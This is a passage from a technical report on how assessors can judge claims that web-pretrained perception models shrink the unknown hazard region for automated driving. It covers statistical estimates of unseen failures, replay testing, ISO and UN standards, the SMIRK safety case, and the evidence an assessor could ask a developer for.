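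Counting hazardous events instead of deaths shortens the test because hazardous events are much more common. But a developer who uses those counts to draw conclusions about deaths has to show that the same mix of events leads to fatal crashes in automated and human-driven cars. Koopman, Kane and Black make the same point about non-fatal crashes.

They also argue that a developer should generally not count distance driven before the last change that could affect safety as evidence that the system is safe, since a fix can introduce a new fault. Replacing the perception model is a major change, so the old system's clean record is weak evidence that the new one is safe. If the developer updates the new model every few weeks, no version will complete 45 million km on test roads.

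### Replaying the same recordings

Two cars on separate drives encounter different objects, and much of the required distance serves only to average out this difference. An assessor can avoid this extra driving by recording the sensor data once and running both perception systems on the same recordings. If a sofa appears in the recordings, both systems process it at the same distance and in the same light.

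Failures that both systems share then cancel out, and only the recordings where exactly one system fails show a difference between them. The required distance depends on how many failures the new model adds. In each row of the table, the old system fails once per million km and the new one half as often, and the test has the same error limits as before.

| Failures removed per million km | Failures added per million km | Recorded distance needed |
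|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 16 million km |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 32 million km |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 45 million km |

Separate drives would take about 90 million km in total for any of these. If the new model only removes failures, replay cuts this by more than four fifths, because eight or so recordings in which only the old system fails are convincing evidence. If the two systems have no failures in common, replay only saves driving the route a second time. The more hazard a model relocates, the less replay helps to measure the net effect. But replay measures the relocation much better than separate drives do, because the removed and added failures come from differences in the systems' behaviour, not in what they happened to meet.

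Measuring the change also takes less checking, because people need to look only at recordings where the systems disagree. This doesn't show how many objects both systems miss, which the assessor would need to know to estimate the absolute level of risk.

However, a recording doesn't change in response to the car. If the new model would have braked two seconds earlier, all the later images would look different, but the replay continues as before. Replay therefore measures perception failures, not the hazardous events that follow from them. Developers can partly address this with simulation. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe converting recorded drives into simulated scenarios in which the vehicle can react. Their project covers the movements of road users, but not what the sensors would see.

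Recordings also reflect the habits of whoever drove the car. Koopman, Kane and Black give the hypothetical example of an emergency braking system that responds badly to obstacles in tight curves. If human drivers slow down for such curves, their data may show no sign of the problem, but an automated car that takes the curves faster would encounter it.

The choice of what to save can bias the result even more. If the cars keep only the moments when the old system failed or the driver intervened, a replay can show failures that the new model removes but none that it adds. The new model will then look better even if it is worse overall. The assessor needs continuous recordings, or a random sample of them, made with the sensors the finished car will have.

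With replay, ordinary cars can collect much of the data, as Koopman, Kane and Black point out about simulation, but someone still has to drive just as far to encounter rare things. They also warn that correcting a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the faults those tests can find. Recordings the developer has already used for corrections are therefore no longer suitable for measuring the unknown region.

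### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply Good-Turing reasoning to machine learning before deployment. They divide everything a system may encounter into states and ask how much of its operation will take place in states with too few examples. If $N_n(x)$ is the number of examples of state $x$ among $n$ samples and $P(x)$ its probability, the blind-spot mass at threshold $\tau$ is

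$$
B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf 1\{N_n(x)<\tau\} .
$$

With $\tau=1$ this is the missing mass. A higher threshold also counts states that have occurred, but too rarely for a developer to rely on the system in them. Another version weights each state by the harm it could do, much like $h_s$ in the risk formula.

None of the data come from driving. One dataset has 1,674 short stretches of wrist-sensor readings from 12 activities, and another has 1,533 stretches from two people in a public collection. The third has 275 hospital admissions, and its states are the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. The blind-spot mass at $\tau=5$ was about 95% for both the wrist-sensor data with finely divided states and the hospital data. In the hospital data, about 261 of the 275 admissions shared their code with at most three others.

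The blind-spot figures depend on how finely one divides the states. In the public collection, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose with it. With coarser diagnosis codes, the hospital figure would fall. This dependence weakens Pal and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the matching figures, that such blind spots are a general property of machine learning in use.

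The published results also don't use the Good-Turing estimate. They use each state's share of the sample as its probability, so a state that never occurred gets a probability of zero. At $\tau=1$, the estimated blind-spot mass is therefore always zero, no matter how much is missing. At higher thresholds the error is small, because the Good-Turing estimate at $\tau$ equals the sample-share estimate at $\tau+1$, so the 95% would if anything be higher.

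A more basic limit is that the measure describes the data, not the perception model. An old detector and a web-trained one with the same road data would have the same blind-spot mass, even if the web-trained one coped better in the sparsely covered states, as the shrinkage claim implies. An assessor could still apply the threshold to types of failure. If engineers need five examples to diagnose a cause, for instance, the thresholded version estimates how much of the failure rate comes from types still too rare to diagnose.

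### Independent events in a stable world

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that failures occur independently, but on the road they often don't. Suppose six test cars pass the same mattress one morning and all fail to detect it. The assessor would record six failures of one type and wouldn't count that type as seen once, even though the fleet has met only one mattress. Clusters like this make the estimate too low. If three of the old system's recurring types each came from a single incident, its count of types seen once should be 15, not 12. The assessor can correct for this by treating all failures with the same cause, place and day as one event.

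Koopman, Kane and Black list causes that affect a whole fleet at once, such as extreme weather or Halloween, when many pedestrians look unusual. A test that includes one Halloween samples that cause only once, even if the cars encounter many people in costume.

The estimate also assumes that the next kilometres will resemble those already driven, so an assessor can't use a summer test to estimate how many kinds of failure snow will cause. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) names software updates and continual changes to a vehicle's surroundings as reasons why earlier experience may no longer be valid.

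A comparison of two systems is less affected by such changes than an absolute figure is, as long as the changes affect both systems about equally. They may not do so when one system uses a web-trained model, whose advantage could be greatest in places where the developer has collected no data. A test in familiar surroundings would then understate the benefit. But recognising new objects may not be enough, because a detector that can identify a kangaroo could still misjudge its distance. Koopman recounts in *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) that a test car in Australia had trouble with kangaroos because its distance estimate assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground.

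### Who decides what counts as a type?

The estimated unseen share depends on how the assessor groups failures into types. If each of the 400 failures is its own type, every type has been seen only once and the estimate is 100%. If the only types are "miss" and "false alarm", the estimate is zero. A reasonable rule is that two failures belong to the same type if an engineer who knew about one would have expected the other. The assessor has to write this rule down before the test and apply it to both systems.

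Maurer shows how to do without fixed types. The assessor needs only a measure of distance between failures, and counts those that are farther than a chosen distance $r$ from all others. The share of such isolated failures estimates the probability that the next one will also be farther than $r$ from everything seen so far. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$
\frac1n+\sqrt{\frac{3}{n\delta}} .
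$$

For 400 failures and 95% confidence, this guarantees only that an estimate of 3% is within 39 percentage points of the truth.

Maurer also gives an upper bound that is more useful here. The assessor takes the last $m$ failures and counts how many were new when they occurred. If 3 of the last 100 were new, the missing mass is at most about 15% with 95% confidence. For the old system, that means up to 60 failures of unseen types per million km, compared with the estimate of 12. The method still depends on the choice of $r$, and the distance measure can mislead the assessor. If it comes from the image encoder of the model under test, two hazards that the encoder confuses will be close together, and neither will count as isolated.

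A statistical rule can also point to a triggering condition that nobody has named. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) attributes unexplained failures to a new triggering condition when they exceed a set share in a given kind of scene. This rule seems better suited to recurring conditions than to the events seen only once that the Good-Turing estimate relies on.

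A developer with millions of kilometres of recordings will be tempted to use a vision-language model to find and label the failures. If the labelling model misses the same objects as the perception model, the count will leave out the failures that matter most. Suppose the old system had 12 types of failure seen once and the new system has 13. The labelling model finds all 12 of the old system's types, because that system fails on different things, but misses four of the new system's because it can't detect those objects either. The assessor counts 9 types for the new system and reports a fall of 25%, when the rate has risen by 8%.

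The model's labels can distort the count even when it finds every failure. If it labels one sofa "sofa" and another "couch", one type seen twice is counted as two types seen once. If it labels a sofa, a wardrobe and a mattress "furniture", three types are counted as one.

Finding the failures therefore requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as a lidar echo from an object that perception did not report, or a safety driver braking when the system would not have. Sorting the failures takes less work. Two people who don't know which system produced which failure could sort the 550 in the example within days.

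### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that finding and fixing unknown hazards one at a time may never make a self-driving car safe enough. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two cars that both meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles and both complete a billion test miles. The cars differ only in how many types of surprise they face. The table's counts of types seen once follow from his assumptions.

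| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Each type occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types discovered | all | 1% |
| Types seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after all fixes | almost certainly none left | 1.01 million |

The developer of the second car has fixed about a thousand faults and gained 1%. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because many rare types together make up much of the total. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe seemingly endless low-probability events as a critical bottleneck. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the argument to ISO 21448. They write that if triggering conditions have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown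 hazardous scenarios for high confidence may be economically infeasible.

The argument matters less for driver assistance. Koopman notes in *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* that if an emergency brake helps in nine cases out of ten and does no harm in the tenth, drivers are better off even though the developer hasn't found every type.

A defender of web-trained models can still reply that pretraining could lower the rate without anyone discovering and fixing types one at a time. If it halves the probability of failure for all 100,000 types at once, the second car goes from one surprise per million miles to one per two million. The assessor can measure this too, because the 68 events needed to detect a halving can come from 68 different types. The required distance depends on how often surprises occur, not on how many types there are.

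The Good-Turing estimate also helps an assessor tell, long before the billion miles are driven, which of Koopman's two situations applies. After 100 million miles, each car has met about 100 surprises. If there are 100 types of surprise, about 37 of those met belong to types seen only once, and if there are 100,000 types, practically all of them do.

A heavy tail makes the estimate more reliable. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can estimate the missing mass with a small relative error for every possible distribution. Light tails are difficult because very few types remain unseen, and the answer depends on the exact probability of the next one or two. They write that heavy tails are "both necessary and sufficient" for estimating the probabilities of rare events. Even with a heavy tail, the error can shrink slowly. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018),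 it shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/2}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for heavier tails. With $\alpha=0.5$, halving the error takes 16 times as many failures.

This reply works only when surprises are frequent enough to count. If they occur once per 100 million km, detecting that the rate had halved would take 4.5 billion km of driving per system, or somewhat less with replay.

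Koopman's position has shifted from discovering unknowns towards coping with those that remain. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he already called for cars that can detect when they are encountering a surprise. In his essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he writes that safety has always depended on whether the remaining risk is tolerable, not on catching every rare case. He doubts that training will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future, and says the industry actually relies on remote human assistants. They can help only if the car requests help when it needs it, so it must still raise an alarm for unfamiliar things. A power cut or an earthquake could also make many cars request help at once, a danger that an average rate per kilometre doesn't capture.

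Koopman and Wagner propose basing the decision to release a car on as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and a firm commitment to learn from near misses in operation. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that ISO 21448 also requires developers to define, before release, a process for monitoring cars in the field. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 15,000 km a year covers 4.5 billion km in three years, enough to measure rates that no test programme can. But the developer gets this data only after the public has driven those kilometres. Koopman and Wagner call this a cyclic dependency, because uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify and only deployment can resolve that uncertainty.

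## What evidence should an assessor ask the developer for?

Test drives can't measure the rarest failures before release, so an assessor has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. The developer chooses most of it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements but let each organisation decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough.

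### What the current rules require

Under ISO 21448, the developer specifies an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. To argue that the car meets it, the developer sets validation targets, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. A separate clause on unknown scenarios requires the developer to produce validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the remaining risk (ISO, 2022).

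A developer can meet the standard without showing that the unknown region has shrunk, because the remaining risk has to satisfy a fixed criterion, not be lower than an earlier car's. The developer needs that claim only to justify something else, such as fewer test kilometres for a car with a web-trained model. An assessor should therefore start by finding out which parts of the safety argument would fail without it.

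Two more ISO documents add guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) extends ISO 21448 to AI. ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, 2025) covers cars that drive themselves at least part of the time, but exempts systems already under development when it appeared.

The UN's vehicle standards forum also adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind worldwide. The rules consist of a regulation and a global technical regulation, and take effect through the countries that apply them.

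| Document | What it covers | Remaining risk from unknown scenarios | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Emergency braking and automation levels 1 to 5 | Validation results and an evaluation of the risk | AI algorithms are in scope, with no separate clause on pretraining |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety-related AI in production vehicles | Extends the approach of ISO 21448 | A life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis to maintenance |
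| ISO/TS 5083 | Automation levels 3 and 4 | Risk acceptance criteria, validation and field monitoring | An advisory annex on AI |
| UN rules | Systems that do all of the driving | A safety case, tests and monitoring after release | The manufacturer has to make the case for the whole system |

The automatic brake in the sofa example only assists a driver, so of these documents only ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to it.

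The UN rules call for tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page that tracks the proposal. The rules don't set a single performance figure that every car must reach, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore include in its safety case the claim that open-vocabulary models shrink the unknown region, and an assessor would have to judge that claim on its merits.

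ISO/PAS 8800 is similarly open. Its introduction explains that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project has to build its own assurance argument. The standard covers AI used as a safety mechanism, which would include an OOD monitor, but it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as a VLM that searches recordings for failures.

The term "pretrained model" does not appear in any clause or annex title in the three ISO documents. ISO 21448 has subclauses on development shared between companies and on elements developed out of context, meaning not for a particular vehicle. A purchased image encoder fits that description, except that its makers probably never considered road safety.

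More detailed guidance is coming but will take time. The second edition of ISO 21448 was a working draft in July 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which is meant to set general requirements that later parts can refine for methods such as machine learning. DIN's planned technical report on measuring AI safety in vehicles, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, dates only from June 2026.

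### A safety case for a known training set

Borg and colleagues describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians on country roads. It exists only in a simulator, and its developers published the software and the complete safety case for its machine-learning component. A radar finds objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a conventional YOLO-family detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks for unfamiliar input. SMIRK always brakes at full power.

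The safety case follows AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that calls for 34 documents, datasets and other items. The safety case's top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The camera software must therefore recognise pedestrians whenever the radar reports an impending collision, and reject false positives "that \[do\] not resemble the training data". The rejection rule is meant to prevent needless braking, which the team considered potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

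That rule would no longer work if a VLM replaced the detector. SMIRK's developers generated their own training images, so they know what "the training data" includes. Borg and colleagues give animals and traffic cones as examples of things that SMIRK must not mistake for pedestrians. CLIP's training data include huge numbers of animals and, very probably, traffic cones, so a monitor that applied the rule literally would accept both as resembling the training data.

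The developer could base the rule on something it controls, such as the road images it used to validate the new detector. The input monitors trained on Cityscapes images work similarly. But such a monitor would also flag unusual scenes that the VLM handles well, so the car would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

The way SMIRK uses its monitor also doesn't suit the sofa example, because the car doesn't brake when the monitor rejects an input. An alarm about a strangely dressed pedestrian could therefore cause a collision. Braking for a sofa would count as an error, because SMIRK leaves other objects to other assistance systems. If a developer wants a VLM so that the car will brake for anything solid, they have to change the top requirement and redo the hazard analysis from there.

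Much of the rest can stay, as the table shows.

| Stage of the safety case | What can stay | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Missed pedestrians and needless braking as the main hazards | New causes, such as misleading lettering |
| Requirements | Limits on misses, false positives and position errors | The rule for rejecting unfamiliar input |
| Data | The specification of the developer's own road images | The content and quality of the pretraining data |
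| Training | The method of recording how the developer trains on its own images | How the supplier trained the encoder |
| Verification | The test procedure | All results, and proof that the test images are new to the model |
| Deployment | The simulated scenarios | All results |

The numerical limits can stay because they apply to the detector's performance, whatever its design. SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images, and it must process ten images per second. A VLM could fail on speed alone, since the fine-tuned ones in *DriveSOTIF* were about six times too slow, though on different hardware.

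It is hard to prove that the test images are new to the model. AMLAS requires verification data to have had no influence on training. SMIRK's developers could guarantee this because they made both the training and the test images. They have since put 185 GB of those images online, so a model trained on a later copy of the web may have learned from the images that would be used to test it.

### Tests that the developer could fail

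A safety case can cite many successful tests and still be weak if the developer chose tests the model was likely to pass. The following tests leave the developer less freedom to do this.

**A sealed hazard list.** People who have no access to the model write a list of road hazards, and the development team doesn't see it until the model is final. Road maintenance crews, tow-truck drivers and insurers would be good authors because they know what ends up on roads. They can give the developer a digital fingerprint of the list in advance, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

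The assessor then stages the hazards on a test track, where this is safe, and runs the old and new detectors on the same recordings. Suppose the old detector misses 40 of 80 hazards and the new one misses 20, having removed 25 failures and added 5. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about three times in 10,000. The result would support the shrinkage claim and count against the relocation claim, since the added failures are fewer than half of those removed.

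But $\lambda$ could still have risen if the five added failures involve much more common things than the 25 removed ones.

The list also contains only hazards that somebody imagined. Two groups working separately can estimate how many they left out, using the capture-recapture method. (Borg and colleagues used it to estimate how much work remained after reviewers had independently inspected SMIRK's specifications.) If the groups list $a$ and $b$ hazards and have $c$ in common, the estimated total is

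$$
\hat N=\frac{ab}{c}.
$$

If one group lists 60 hazards and the other lists 50, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. The groups named 80 hazards between them, so about 20 are missing from both lists. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to think of the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap $c$ too large.

The assessor should ask for test results on objects designed after the model's training data were collected, such as a new delivery robot. The model cannot have seen pictures of these objects, so the results help show whether it has a general ability to recognise things or only recognises what its training data covered. The assessor should pair each new object with an older one of similar size and shape, because new objects may simply be harder to see.

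Suppose a web-trained detector finds 90% of the older objects and 75% of the new ones, while a conventional detector finds 60% and 55%. The web-trained detector drops 15 points and the conventional one drops 5, so about 10 points of the web-trained detector's result on older objects probably come from its training data covering those objects. It still leads by 20 points on the new objects, which would support a general ability, though a smaller one than its 30-point lead on older objects suggests.

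This test works best for old models. CLIP dates from 2021, so an assessor can choose from five years of newer products, but very few products are newer than a model trained last summer. The cutoff date can also be uncertain, since a supplier may have trained the image encoder, the text encoder and the final detector on data from different years. Even a new product often resembles older ones, and its maker may have published pictures of it long before the launch.

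Before the test, the developer should give the assessor a **frozen query set**, which fixes the exact query words, phrase templates, thresholds and image settings. Otherwise the developer can try many versions and report the best. Suppose 20 wordings are equally good, and each finds 70 of 100 hazards on average. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will find about 78 by luck alone. Results from wordings tested on the same images are usually correlated, so the real gain would be smaller.

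Freezing the query set would also have prevented the problem in the study by Loukas and colleagues, where the queries included a phrase written for each test case. A developer can still write long, specific phrases, but has to write them without knowing the hazards.

To find out what pretraining contributed, an assessor can ask for an **encoder swap**, in which the developer builds a version of the new system with a conventional encoder and leaves everything else the same. Comparing the new car with its predecessor is not enough, because they usually differ in more than pretraining. The developer may also have collected more road images, improved the detector's design or retuned the planner.

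Suppose the old system detects 60% of unlisted obstacles in time, the new one 75%, and the new one with a conventional encoder 72%. Pretraining then accounts for only 3 points of the 15-point improvement. All three systems have to run at the same false-alarm rate, because any of them would detect more obstacles with a lower detection threshold.

Developers often can't swap the encoder without changing something else. An open-vocabulary detector needs an encoder that works with text, so switching to a conventional encoder also means switching to a fixed class list. The developer may also put less effort into tuning the conventional version, which makes pretraining look better than it is. A separate team could tune that version instead, with the same budget and road data.

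The assessor should ask the developer how many perception failures are missed by lidar, safety drivers and human reviewers. These are less likely than the developer's own VLM to share the perception system's blind spots, but they can still miss failures. One way to measure this is to place obstacles along a closed route, identify those the perception system misses, and check how many of them the reviewers find.

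The share of failures that reviewers find can change the conclusion. In the earlier example, the old system had 12 failure types seen once and the new one had 9. If reviewers find 80% of the old system's failures but only 60% of the new one's, the corrected figures are both about 15, and the apparent improvement disappears.

People also need to review a random sample of recordings, including some in which no sensor disagreed with perception, because lidar alone does not reveal every perception error. For example, when the car mistakes a person printed on a van for a real one, lidar correctly detects a solid object there, so its data doesn't expose the mistake.

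### Searching the pretraining data

An assessor with access to the pretraining data could check whether the test images are new to the model. A search by image similarity can find copies even when the captions differ. A test image with a copy in the pretraining data is not valid evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar things. If the search finds no copies, the test images are probably new, although it could miss a cropped or heavily edited copy.

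A caption search can also give an early warning. If "tyre tread" hardly appears in hundreds of millions of captions, the developer should test tyre treads thoroughly. Many matches would be much less informative, since the pictures may show new tyres in shops.

For many models, nobody outside the company that trained them can search the training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, and the companies behind the leading generative VLMs don't publish theirs either. A carmaker that buys such a model may know as little about the data as the assessor does.

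The most direct substitute is an encoder trained on a public dataset such as LAION-400M, because anyone can check the data. It may be less accurate than the encoder it replaces.

If the developer keeps the closed model, the supplier could run the search while the assessor watches, and report only the counts and any copies it finds. The search should come after the tests with the sealed list, because the search terms would reveal the hazards. The assessor has to trust that the supplier searched all of the data, including what it used for later fine-tuning.

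Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts that are rare in one web dataset tend to be rare in others, so an assessor can also use a public dataset to decide which concepts to test when the training data is closed. The public dataset can't establish whether a particular image was in the closed data.

These substitutes don't remove the need for the sealed list or the test with newer objects, neither of which requires access to the training data. For a closed model, those two tests should carry more weight in the safety case than anything the supplier says about how much data it used.

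### When the developer has to repeat the tests

A safety case describes one version of a system in one operating area. ISO/PAS 8800 has a subclause on re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, and ISO/TS 5083 covers change management after release. The UN rules also cover software updates and in-service monitoring, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. The assessor and developer can agree in advance on which changes require which tests.

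The developer needs to repeat all the tests after replacing or retraining the encoder, because either change can affect the result for any object. If the supplier hosts the model or updates it remotely, the developer also needs a way to ensure that the tested version is the one in use.

Changing the query set or thresholds doesn't change the encoder, so the developer doesn't need to repeat the corpus search. But adding one word to the query set can change the label of an unrelated object, so the developer has to test the whole set again on a new sealed list.

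When the car moves to a new area, the hazards may change even if the software stays the same. People who know the local roads should then write a new list of hazards. A car approved in Germany would need a new list before it drives in Australia, and that list would probably include kangaroos.

Each sealed list can test performance on unknown hazards only once, because the developer knows its contents afterwards. If updates are frequent, the list's writers could write 240 hazards at the start and divide them at random into six batches of 40, so that each update gets a fresh batch. However, smaller batches can detect only larger changes. The developer should also keep testing on the opened batches, to check that an update hasn't brought back an old failure, such as missing the sofa.

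The table lists the evidence an assessor could ask for. It includes the monitor's detection rate and the replay of recordings, because a developer's argument may depend on both.

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | Result that would count against the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions replayed on the same recordings | Shrinkage: $\lambda$ has fallen | The rate of failures of unidentified types is level or higher | Needs millions of kilometres, and the recordings don't react to the car |
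| The same replay, compared by type of failure | Relocation: most of the hazard has moved | Added failures amount to less than half of those removed | Rare types may not occur in the recordings |
| Sealed hazard list | Shrinkage, for hazards the developer didn't know | The new version misses as many hazards as the old one, or more | Ignores how often vehicles meet each hazard |
| Objects newer than the training data | The benefit extends beyond what the web data cover | The lead over a conventional detector disappears for new objects | Few suitable objects, and uncertain cutoff dates |
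| Frozen query set and thresholds | The reported scores apply to the car as released | Scores drop clearly on hazards that nobody used for tuning | Doesn't make the test hazards typical of the road |
| Encoder swap | Pretraining caused the improvement | A conventional encoder does about as well at the same false-alarm rate | Hard to keep everything else equal |
| Failures found by lidar or people | The failure counts are fair to both versions | Reviewers find a smaller share of the new version's known misses | Lidar and people also overlook failures |
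| Search of the pretraining data | The test images are new to the model | The search finds copies of them | Impossible for outsiders when the data are closed |
| Monitor's detection rate on objects that perception missed | The monitor makes up for perception's failures | It flags few of these objects | Few such cases to measure |
| Repeated tests after each change | The earlier evidence still applies | An old failure returns, or the results on a fresh list are worse | Uses up sealed hazards quickly |
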